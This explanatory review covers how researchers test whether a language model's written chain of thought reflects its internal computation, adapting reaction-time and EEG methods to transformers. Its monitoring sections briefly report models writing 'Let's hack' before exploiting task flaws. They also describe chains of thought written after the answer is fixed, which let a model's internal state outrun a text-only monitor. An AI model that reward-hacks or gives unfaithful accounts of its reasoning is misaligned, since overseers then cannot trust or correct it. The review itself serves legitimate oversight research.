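# Timing Internal Computation Against Visible Chain-of-Thought Steps to Test Faithfulness

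## Chains of thought, faithfulness and the question of timing

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes, one small piece at a time, before its final answer. Given the problem 17 × 6 + 5, a model might write "17 times 6 is 102. Adding 5 gives 107." and then answer 107. Writing out steps helps models solve problems they otherwise get wrong, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length. This training rewards a correct final answer and places few constraints on the form of the steps.

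The steps read like an account of how the model reached its answer, and sometimes they are. But a model can also compute 107 internally before it writes anything, then produce the sentence about 102 afterwards, and the text would be the same in either case. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by comparing when 102 or 107 forms inside the model with where the number appears in the text.

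### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention one that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector one layer at a time. The vector at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the revision in a form that comes to this, with some rescaling left out:

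state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what the position already holds. Each layer adds to the vector, so a number that one layer computes can stay there for later layers to use.

Attention lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions, which matters a great deal for timing. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. So if the text so far is "17 times 6 is", the run at the word "is" has to produce 102. On the next run, 102 is part of the input, and the model processes it in the same way as the 17 and the 6.

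Computation can therefore be timed in two ways, by layers at a single token position or by tokens along the text. It can advance through the layers while the model writes no new tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, shows this with a problem one operation longer than the running example. Given the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any steps. The whole calculation took place at the last token of the prompt. In the hidden states there, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, at roughly 70 percent of the model's depth. The next value, 42, followed about eight percent further up, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

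A large current model does not need to write 102 to reach 107. On longer problems it does need to write down intermediate results, because information within a run moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose that 102 forms at layer 60 of some position. Later positions can pick it up through attention, but only from layer 61 upwards, and the model cannot finish if the remaining work needs more layers than it has left. If the model writes 102 down, the token enters the next run at the first layer, and all the layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the chain of thought is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, and they call it a form of working memory. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) similarly describes written tokens as external memory for stepwise computation,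 but adds that models often run several pathways in parallel while they write, some of them shortcuts. A model may therefore write out steps but reach its answer by another pathway.

The token at a given position also does not show what the model is computing there. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations*, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the hidden states contained "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven". In the last layers, the rest of "crookedly" replaced both.

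### Faithful, plausible, post hoc

Definitions of faithfulness usually start from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. Readers therefore cannot test faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks good. They also cannot test it by checking the explanation against the correct answer, because a model's mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its successes do.

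In the arithmetic example, "17 times 6 is 102" is true, relevant and easy to follow, so the chain is very plausible. But whether it is faithful depends on what happened in the hidden states, which readers can't determine from the text alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for faithfulness. It requires the written reasoning to be sound, to be causally relevant to the answer and to disclose all the relevant causes. A step is causally irrelevant if it could be reversed without changing the answer. The soundness requirement goes beyond Jacovi and Goldberg's older definition. For example, a model that miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112, writes 112 and uses it to reach its answer has accurately reported bad arithmetic, so its chain of thought is faithful under the older definition but not the stricter one. The older definition is more useful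 for questions of timing because it concerns only whether the report matches the process. In what follows, a faithful chain of thought is one that correctly reports the computation that produced the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it differs from the model's actual computation. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For example, the same model could easily work out long multiplications in its chain of thought but compute the answers to short ones before writing it.

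A chain of thought is post hoc if the model writes it after settling on the answer internally. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use the term for cases where the answer is fixed before the chain begins, and they call such an answer "pre-committed". Post hoc and unfaithful are related terms, but they don't mean the same thing. A model could silently compute 102, then 107, and then write down those two steps. Its chain would be post hoc but would still correctly describe a calculation that happened before the chain was written.

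### Why the difference matters to people who check models

Companies and researchers increasingly read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that scan the text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring has caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. The paper gives two reasons why this can work. A model has to put its reasoning into words on hard enough tasks, for the architectural reason above, and it tends to do so even on easier ones, such as 17 × 6 + 5. Monitoring that relies on this tendency is less reliable, since later training could remove it.

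Outside AI safety, the worry is that people will trust chains of thought when they shouldn't. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". The engineers then look for the wrong fault. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, Barez and colleagues found 244 that treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in work on medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

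Researchers disagree about how worrying unfaithful chains of thought are. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the Canadian research institute Amii reviews early experiments in which models used hints without reliably mentioning them, and concludes that chains of thought should not be used to ensure safety. That seems too strong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the traces are incomplete but still want monitors as one safeguard among several. A monitor that catches some misbehaviour is better than none, though a clean trace does not prove that nothing is wrong.

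*Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that if a model's answer is settled well before the text gives any sign of it, a monitor that sees only the text may lag behind the model's internal state. This problem may be growing. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent gains in what leading models can do without a written chain of thought already cast doubt on the future of monitoring, though it also finds that suitable training can make chains more informative.

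### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a chosen quantity from a hidden state. To look for the product in the running example, a researcher would collect many problems of the form a × b + c, record the hidden state at the same layer and position in each, and train the probe to output a × b. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant. If the probe beats a stated baseline on new problems, the product is decodable at that layer and position. This does not show that the model uses the product. The survey by Barez and colleagues notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers that no later layer reads. A powerful enough probe could also read 17 and 6 from the hidden state and multiply them itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run control tasks, in which they give the inputs random labels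 and see how well the probe can learn them.

The logit lens needs no training. It passes the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly through the model's own output layer, which ranks the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Readings from early layers are often nonsense because layers before the last don't always store information in the format the output layer uses. Anthropic's researchers used a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state at a given layer affects the model's present and later output, averaged over many texts. Another variant, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps in between. In a timing study, that bias would make the answer, 107, appear too early and might hide the intermediate step, 102,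 altogether. All these lenses normally read single tokens, so they can't show 102 whole if the model splits it into two.

Forced answering can be done without access to the hidden states. The experimenter supplies the first part of a chain of thought, cuts it off, adds a cue such as "The answer is" and records what the model writes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this at natural boundaries in the reasoning, such as the ends of sentences. It allows only 16 tokens for an early answer and excludes replies in which the model resumes calculating, because those would measure calculation done after the cut. The paper also distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer at a given point from whether the answer stays right at every later point. A model might produce the correct answer, 107, after the first sentence, lose it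 after the second and recover it by the end. The commitment time is the position from which the answer no longer changes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the model's own preference among the possible answers, so a model can also commit to a wrong answer, such as 117.

Interventions, the remaining tool, are the only way to test whether the model uses the information found with the other tools. In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the hidden state at a chosen strength and observes the output. The direction can be computed by averaging the hidden states for each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so Cox and colleagues compare their steering with changes of equal size in unrelated directions.

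Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. When a hidden state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower replaces the corresponding one, the model answers Paris. In the running example, one could copy a state from a run on 17 × 8 + 5 into another run before the model has written anything. If the model then writes 136 and 141, the state carried information that the model used to produce its steps and its answer. That information might have been the product, 136, or only the factor 8.

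Ablation removes a direction from the hidden state, typically the one a probe has learned to read. If removing the probe's direction for 102 stops the model from reaching 107, the model was probably relying on that direction. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### When do 102 and 107 exist?

The simplest timing question is when each number first forms inside the model, and how long before it appears in the text. Suppose each word, number and full stop in the chain counts as one token, and position 0 is the last token of the prompt. The writing time is then position 5 for 102 and position 10 for 107. A number's lead is its writing time minus the position at which it first forms inside the model.

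| Possible history | 102 forms at | Lead of 102 | 107 forms at | Lead of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out each number just before writing it | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| The model has both numbers before it writes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| The model has the product early and adds 5 once 102 is on the page | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A lead of one token is the ordinary minimum, because the run at position 4 has to produce the token at position 5, so it is not evidence against the chain's faithfulness. In the second history, the position clock shows no difference between the two numbers, and only the layer clock could show whether 102 came first. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) follows both clocks at once for a similar reason. It treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the movement of information through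 the hidden states and its gradual appearance in the text.

All three histories can end in the same text and the same answer. The table does not define "forms", and the measured timing can depend on the method used. For example, a probe might find 107 in the hidden states at position 0, even though the same model writes something else when forced to answer there.

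## How psychology and neuroscience time hidden mental stages

Psychologists face the same difficulty in studying people. In a typical experiment, a person sees a stimulus and presses a key, and the experimenter records the reaction time between them. The experimenter can only infer what the person did in that time, such as recognising the stimulus or choosing a key. Since the 1860s, researchers have developed several ways to divide this time into stages. The older methods use reaction times alone, and the newer ones add recordings of brain activity.

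### Subtracting one reaction time from another

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published the oldest method in 1868. He compared three tasks, which he labeled a, b and c (Hanover College, *PSY/CS330 Human Factors*, 2001). The a-task has one stimulus and one response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. The c-task has several stimuli, but people respond to only one of them, such as by pressing a key for red and doing nothing for green. In the b-task, each stimulus has its own response, such as the left key for red and the right key for green. Unlike the a-task, the c-task requires people to identify the stimulus, so subtracting the a-task time from the c-task time should give the time identification takes. The b-task also requires people to choose between responses, so subtracting the c-task time from the b-task time should give the time selection takes. For example, if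 the a-task took 200 ms, the c-task 250 ms and the b-task 290 ms, identification would take 50 ms and selection 40 ms.

The method assumes that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. This assumption, usually called "pure insertion" (*Mental chronometry*), often fails. According to a University of Rochester lecture, people sometimes take longer on the c-task than on the b-task, which would give selection a negative duration. One reason is that people doing the c-task still have to decide whether to press. People also prepare a response more fully when it is the only one they might need, so movement time differs between tasks.

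In a language model, the obvious substitute for milliseconds is the number of tokens the model writes while reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested whether these counts add up. They took 250 pairs of unrelated competition mathematics problems, gave 11 models each problem alone and then both together, and compared the length of the joint reasoning with the total of the separate lengths. The average discrepancy was between 32 and 53 percent of that total, depending on the model. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,197 tokens for a squaring problem, but only 817 for a problem that required working out a sum before squaring. Subtraction therefore gives minus 380 tokens for the sum, a result as awkward as Donders's negative durations.

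The models did write more when problems required more work. The same paper used 40 question templates, each in 30 versions that required between one and 30 repetitions of an operation, and the overall rank correlation between repetitions and tokens was at least 0.875 for every model. Token counts therefore rank problems well by the work they need, but they don't divide into durations for the separate steps. After fine-tuning on solutions chosen for their additive lengths, the smallest model's discrepancy also fell from 53 to 31 percent. Additive lengths can therefore be a learned writing pattern, and finding them would not show that a model has separate internal stages.

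### Making two steps harder at once

Saul Sternberg proposed a different approach in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The experimenter makes parts of the task harder instead of inserting a stage. Suppose that people normally need 500 ms to respond to a digit, that blurring the digit adds 40 ms, and that an awkward assignment of digits to keys adds 60 ms. The key measurement is how long people take when they face both difficulties at once.

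| Condition | If the delays add | If the delays compound |
|---|---|---|
| Neither difficulty | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Blurred digit | 540 ms | 540 ms |
| Awkward keys | 560 ms | 560 ms |
| Both | 600 ms | 650 ms |

The quantity to compute is the interaction:

time with both − time with blur only − time with awkward keys only + time with neither

The extra delay, beyond the sum of the delays that each difficulty causes alone, is zero in the middle column and 50 ms in the right-hand one. A total delay of 100 ms is expected if the person first reads the digit and then chooses a key, and each difficulty slows a different stage. A total of 150 ms suggests that both difficulties slow the same stage.

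This reasoning assumes that the stages run one after the other and that each factor affects only its own stage. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses a case where researchers disputed both assumptions. People named the ink colour of words that spelled out colour names. Pale ink and a word that conflicted with the ink each slowed them down, and the delays added. Sternberg took this as support for two stages, discriminating the colour and then retrieving its name. Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney, who had presented the data, argued that a single-process model could explain them equally well. Sternberg replied that their simulation was not additive, because the extra delay from a conflicting word varied between 1.00 and 1.77 units over five levels of ink saturation, when it should have been constant.

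Sternberg thinks additivity makes stages more likely but does not prove them. In a cascade model, for example, average reaction times can be additive even though a later process starts on partial results before the earlier one has finished. But all the rival models he knew of also had distinct processes that the factors could change separately. Additivity is therefore better evidence that two processes are separate than that they run one after the other. He also insists that a stage is a period of processing, not a place, so a later stage may reuse the machinery of an earlier one. This definition fits transformers, which send every token through the same layers.

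No published study appears to apply the additive-factor method to a language model. An experiment would be easy to set up with problems like 17 × 6 + 5, varying the difficulty of the multiplication and whether the addition needs a carry. The number of written tokens would be a poor measure, because a chain with one sentence per operation would give additive lengths whatever happened inside the model. A better measure would be the layer at which the answer reaches the top of the logit lens ranking on problems the model solves without writing out steps. This measure is also limited, since a model may run out of layers on a problem with two hard steps and get the answer wrong.

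### Tokens and layers as reaction times

Most work that borrows from mental chronometry is less ambitious and tests whether problems that take people longer also take models longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, took the most of both. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 across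 tasks, though the second figure rests on only a handful of points, one per task.

The result drew several criticisms, which Hu and Wang summarise. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on its accuracy in five of six tasks. They noted that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and suspected that most of the tokens come from a learned habit of wordiness. Dujmović objected that the same problems can be hard for two systems that work differently. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were comparing how effort is best spread over problems and made no claim about the algorithm.

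Hu and Wang then ran two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks at three effort settings. The correlations with human times were all positive, from 0.24 to 0.91, and barely changed with the setting. This stability is weak evidence, because the setting also barely changed the length of the chains, and hardly at all on arithmetic. Their comparison of closely matched arithmetic problems is more informative. They varied one feature at a time, such as the number of digits or the need to carry, and the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people on problems written in digits but not on those written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed much the same pattern.

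Hu and Wang accept that this doesn't settle whether the chains are faithful, but they think it limits how unfaithful the chains can be. That limit seems loose, because a sentence about carrying the one takes up the same number of tokens whether the model carried it while writing or had already done so at the end of the prompt. Hu and Wang also mention an experiment that shows how easily length can stop tracking difficulty. When smaller models learned to imitate the chains of larger ones, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the chains kept their form.

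Results on other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that ask for the most likely explanation. Longer items take longer to read, and item length alone correlated with human times at 0.67. After controlling for length, the correlation between GPT-OSS-120B's token counts and human times was still highly significant. In content moderation, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that both people and models took longer when the experimenters made decisions harder by holding important features of the cases constant. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on 50 invented words, and only one model, o4-mini, wrote more about the words that slowed people down.

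A transformer's layers can be used to time its computation without relying on the text it writes. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) applied the logit lens to 18 language models and a similar method to two vision models. For most tasks, it paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one, such as Springfield and Chicago for the capital of Illinois, and tracked the model's preference between them from layer to layer. Its "time to decision" is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer. This layer generally came later for questions with a tempting alternative. On those questions, the mid-sized model OLMo-2 13B on average favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the capital by the end.

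In many of the settings that Hu and colleagues tested, such measures also improved predictions of human behaviour beyond what the model's final probabilities could predict. The behaviour included response times, deleted keystrokes and the curve of the mouse's path to an answer. Time to decision is close to a commitment time counted in layers, but it tracks only when the model comes to prefer the correct answer. If the model never does, its score is the last layer, even if it settled on a wrong answer earlier.

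Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Chain-of-Thought* that, on 15 tasks that each combined two operations, models carried out the operations one after the other across their layers. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same in Anthropic's arithmetic example. There is therefore good evidence that models solve short problems in sequential internal steps.

### Averaging brain signals around an event

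Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and a single trial is mostly noise. Researchers repeat the task many times, line up the recordings on a common event and average them. Averaging cancels out activity with no fixed relation to the event, leaving the activity that regularly accompanies it. The event can be the stimulus or the response, and comparing the two alignments helps show where a process falls between them.

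The standard example is the lateralized readiness potential. Shortly before someone moves the right hand, the voltage over the left motor cortex becomes more negative than the voltage over the right, and for the left hand it is the other way round. For each trial, the researcher subtracts the voltage on the same side as the moving hand from the voltage on the opposite side, and then averages over left-hand and right-hand trials so that any permanent difference between the sides cancels. When the result departs from zero, the brain has begun to prepare one particular hand. The time from the stimulus to that point covers perception and choice, and the time from that point to the key press covers the movement. If blurring the stimulus lengthens only the earlier interval, it has slowed something that happens before the hand is selected. (Benjamin Libet's experiments on conscious intention used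 a related potential that doesn't depend on the hand.)

Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, used both kinds of alignment while 35 skilled typists read sentences, memorised them briefly and typed them out. The researchers recorded some typists with EEG and others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields. The MEG response began at the back of the head when they aligned the signals to the appearance of each word. When they aligned the signals to the keystrokes instead, they found activity over the motor areas that differed between left-hand and right-hand keys.

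Averaging assumes that the process happens at roughly the same time relative to the chosen event on every trial. If it doesn't, the average can show a pattern that didn't occur on any trial. Suppose a signal jumps abruptly from low to high, at 200 ms on some trials and at 250, 300 or 350 ms on others. The average then climbs gradually from 200 to 350 ms. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the slow rise in averaged recordings of brain activity during decisions exists on single trials.

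Researchers can align hidden states in the same way, for instance on the token where the text first states 102. Averaging over many problems then carries the same risk. If a model had 107 from the start on half of the problems and worked it out at position 9 on the rest, the average curve would stay at about 50 percent until position 9 and then rise to 100. That would look like a half-formed answer that firms up during the chain, even though this didn't happen on any single problem.

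### Training a decoder at one moment and testing it at others

Neuroscientists use the word "decoder" for what machine learning researchers call a probe. In time-resolved decoding, they train a separate decoder for each moment before and after an event. The decoders' accuracies show when information is present in the signal, but not whether the brain keeps it in the same form. In 2014, Jean-Rémi King and Stanislas Dehaene described a method for testing this, called temporal generalization. Researchers test each decoder at every moment and arrange the scores in a matrix, with a row for each training moment and a column for each testing moment. If the information stays in the same form, a decoder trained at one moment works at the others, and the high scores fill a square. If the form keeps changing, each decoder works only near its own training moment, and the high scores lie along the diagonal.

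The typists' matrices were diagonal. A key press lasted about 100 ms on average, but Zhang and colleagues could decode the letter from 480 ms before the press until 640 ms after the release. They could decode up to five successive letters from brain activity at a single instant. Yet a decoder trained at the moment of the key press worked for only about 280 ms. Words could be decoded over 2.8 seconds, with a decoder that worked for 360 ms. The researchers suggest that this changing neural code keeps neighbouring letters from interfering with each other. The levels of language also appeared in order before each word, from context to word, syllable and letter.

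*Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly changing code at a much smaller scale. The researchers recorded from eight 64-electrode arrays, each 3.2 mm across, in the brains of two patients who tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Within single arrays, they found information about phonemes, syllables and words together, and about earlier and later items as well as the current one.

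If the timing of a process varies from trial to trial, the matrix's diagonal spreads out and can look like a stable code. A decoder trained at one moment may also fail at another only because the signal is weaker there. As with any probe, successful decoding doesn't show that the brain uses the information.

For a language model, the moments can be token positions or layers. The accuracies below are invented examples for probes that test for the final answer to problems of the form a × b + c. As before, position 0 is the end of the prompt, and the model writes the answer at position 10.

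| Probe trained at | Tested at position 0 | Tested at position 6 | Tested at position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 90% | 12% | 10% |
| Position 6 | 11% | 92% | 60% |
| Position 9 | 10% | 55% | 95% |

The rest of the matrix casts doubt on what the diagonal alone would suggest, that the model has the answer before it writes a word. The probe trained at position 9, just before the model writes the answer, can decode almost nothing at position 0. The model may store the answer in another format there, or the probe trained at position 0 may be doing the arithmetic itself. If the probe from position 9 had scored 90 percent at position 0, the evidence for an early answer would be much stronger. Studies that train a new probe at every position, as some of the arithmetic experiments do, give only the diagonal unless they also test the probes at other positions.

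### Locating stages trial by trial

John Anderson, Jelmer Borst and colleagues used hidden semi-Markov models to handle variable timing. A hidden Markov model represents a system as passing through a series of unseen states, which researchers infer from the signals each state tends to produce. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every moment, so very short stays are the most common. This is implausible for mental stages, which need some minimum time. A semi-Markov model instead gives each state its own distribution of durations.

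The hidden multivariate pattern model is a recent related method. It assumes that a brief event separates each stage from the next, and that each event produces a pattern across the scalp electrodes that stays the same from trial to trial, though its timing can vary. Software estimates the patterns and their likely times together, adding events as long as they improve the fit enough. This gives estimated event times for every trial, so researchers can measure each interval separately.

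In one experiment of this kind, 26 people judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The experimenters raised the contrast of both patches while keeping the difference between them fixed, which makes the patches easier to see but harder to tell apart. The fitted model had three events between the stimulus and the key press. With higher contrast, the interval before the second event got shorter and the interval before the third got longer, as expected if people were perceiving the patches in the earlier interval and deciding between them in the later one. The two effects partly cancel in the overall reaction times.

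The method works only if every trial contains the same events in the same order. It can also find events in a process that has none. When the researchers simulated a decision signal that built up gradually, the model again found three events, although they could distinguish the simulated data from the real data by examining the signal's shape more closely. So even if such a model fits the data, the stages may not be discrete.

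### Do reasoning traces have distinct phases?

Long chains of thought seem well suited to this type of analysis. They typically begin by restating the problem, move on to calculations and checks, and end with an answer. If the hidden states fell into corresponding phases, researchers could look for the moment when a model stops working out its answer and starts writing it up.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, report finding such phases. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains from eight models, giving roughly 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They fitted a switching linear dynamical system, in which each of a few regimes has its own linear rule for turning the present state into the next, and the system switches between regimes with certain probabilities. With four regimes, the model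 accounted for 68 percent of the variation in new data, compared with 51 percent for a single linear rule. They interpret the regimes as activities such as breaking a problem down, putting together an answer or getting stuck in a loop.

The improvement is real, but four straight lines also fit a smooth curve better than one does, so a process without phases could produce the same improvement. Carson and Reisizadeh left out the smallest changes between sentences to reduce noise, which would tend to make the remaining changes look more like jumps. They also did not check the four regimes against independent labels of the text's function.

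Gupta and Kumar made that check in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* (2026). They fitted the same kind of switching model to layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 997 chains of thought on problems from the MATH benchmark, and compared its regimes with the phases of the reasoning. There was almost no agreement, with a score of at most 0.005, where 1 is a perfect match. The regimes instead tracked position in the text and token type. Hidden states shifted slightly at the boundaries between phases, by about 0.3 standard deviations along one of the main directions of variation. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process.

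Their evidence against this method is strong, but results from one layer of one model are not enough to support the general conclusion. They also found that the directions in which the hidden states vary most are unrelated to the directions that separate the phases. Standard compression methods keep the directions with the most variation and discard the ones that separate the phases, so a switching model fitted to compressed data could miss phases that exist.

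In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) first used a language model to label the text of each step in the chains of four small reasoning models as setup, computation, checking or final answer. Computation followed computation 72 percent of the time, and 98 percent of chains began with setup. Failed chains moved from computation to checking more often than successful ones, and went back to computation less often. Chang and colleagues then clustered the hidden states within each category and found that the cluster in which a step ended sometimes predicted what came next. In one model, setup steps led to more setup 80 percent of the time when they ended in one cluster, but only 35 percent of the time when they ended in another.

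This is evidence that hidden states contain information about the course of the reasoning beyond the label of the current step. It doesn't show that the states fall into phases by themselves, because the labels came from the text and the clustering procedure always divides the data into groups. Of these papers, only Gupta and Kumar's tests whether phases emerge without labels and match the text, and there they didn't. It would be unwise to design a timing test that depends on a chain having a clean break between working something out and writing it up. The model's answer may settle gradually, in which case the commitment time depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

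### What changes when the subject is a transformer

Much of the effort in these methods goes into overcoming poor recordings. EEG picks up a blurred mixture of signals from a few dozen places on the scalp. With an open-weight model, researchers can read every activation at every layer and position without measurement noise. They still need many examples to train a probe, and problems still differ, but they don't need to average recordings to make a signal visible.

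Researchers who study models can also run the same trial again. A person is never in the same state for a second attempt at a sum, because the first leaves memories and fatigue, but a model starts afresh each time. If the experimenter turns off random sampling, as Hu and Wang did, the model should write the same text again. The experimenter can then change a single hidden state and see what difference it makes, which reaction-time experiments on people don't allow.

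Other differences make the old methods harder to apply to language models. A standard transformer sends each token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is trivial or completes a difficult calculation. A single run therefore has no reaction time in Donders's sense, and difficulty can show up only in the layer at which an answer settles or in the number of tokens the model writes. The written text also feeds back into the model. Zhang and colleagues could remove most of this feedback for typists by keeping the letters off the screen. But once 102 is in a model's text, a probe that finds 102 may only be detecting the written number, so the informative readings are those taken before the model writes it.

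No published study appears to apply this whole set of methods to the faithfulness of chains of thought. Decoding is widely used, and researchers have tried token counts, switching models and layer times, but mostly to compare models with people or to describe how reasoning unfolds. They do not seem to have tried the additive-factor method, which most directly addresses whether two steps are separate.

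A combined study could again use problems like 17 × 6 + 5, vary the difficulty of the multiplication and the addition independently, and record the layer and token at which each result becomes decodable. If the model calculates as it writes, a harder addition should delay the final answer, 107, but not the product, 102. If the model has computed both numbers before it starts writing, both difficulties should affect the layers at which they become decodable at the end of the prompt, and have little effect on anything later. Temporal generalization would help show whether the model or the probe had computed a 107 that was decoded early.

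## What a gap in time can and cannot prove

Even perfect timings would not settle whether a chain of thought is faithful. If we know only that a model had its final answer long before writing it, we cannot tell whether the steps in between are an invention, a correct report of work the model had already done, or a second calculation that agrees with the first.

### Commitment time, writing time and lead

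With positions numbered as before, let the formation time F(v) be the first position where a chosen measure finds a value v inside the model, and W(v) its writing time. Then:

lead L(v) = W(v) − F(v)

For the final answer a, researchers often replace the formation time with a stricter one:

commitment time C(a) = the first position from which the measure gives a at every position up to W(a)

Suppose a probe detects 107 at position 4, 117 at position 7, and 107 again from position 9 onwards, and 107 appears in the text at position 20. The lead is then 16 tokens measured from formation time (position 4) and 11 tokens measured from commitment time (position 9).

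A lead of one token is trivial, since a model normally has to give 102 a high score at position 11 to write it at position 12. Leads of two or three tokens are hardly more informative when a stock phrase precedes the number. In "17 times 6 is 102", the model already has both factors at the 6, before it writes "is".

Random sampling can remove even the one-token lead. If the model gives 102 a 60 percent probability and 112 a 40 percent probability, the random draw decides between them, so no probe at position 11 could find the choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. Suppose the software takes the top-scoring token until that last question and samples at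 random only for the last reply. The model's state before the question is then identical in every game, yet the replies can differ, so the model can't have picked 7 beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later report as proof of an earlier choice.

Forced answering can lead to the same mistake. The cue "The answer is" adds tokens that the model processes before it replies. If a model cut off at position 4 answers 107, this shows only that it can produce 107 after reading the cue. It may not have settled on 107 before then.

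### Three histories of one text

A slightly wordier chain for 17 × 6 + 5 might have 102 at token 12 and 107 at token 20. Here are three ways the model could have produced it.

| Case | 102 readable from | 107 readable from | Lead of 102 | Lead of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| C | 11 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

In case A, the model calculates as it writes out the steps. In case B, it multiplies and then adds internally, and afterwards writes out both steps, so the chain of thought is post hoc but faithful.

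In case C, 107 is present at position 2, but 102 appears only when the model is about to write it. In the written chain, 107 comes from adding 5 to 102, but the model seems to have reached 107 some other way. It might have remembered the answer, or combined a rough size (a bit over 100) with a last digit, since 7 × 6 + 5 ends in 7.

A researcher who timed only the final answer would see leads of 16 and 18 tokens and put B and C in the same class, but the two differ in the order of their intermediate values. In B, 102 comes two positions before 107, and in C it comes nine positions after.

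The order in which the numbers appear is still not proof. In case C, the probe may have missed an early 102 because the model stored it in a format the probe had not learned. In case B, the layers have to be in the right order as well as the tokens. Suppose 102 first forms at layer 50 of position 2, and 107 at layer 20 of position 4. Information can't return to an earlier layer until the model writes it down, so this 102 can't have contributed to that 107, even though the token order looks right.

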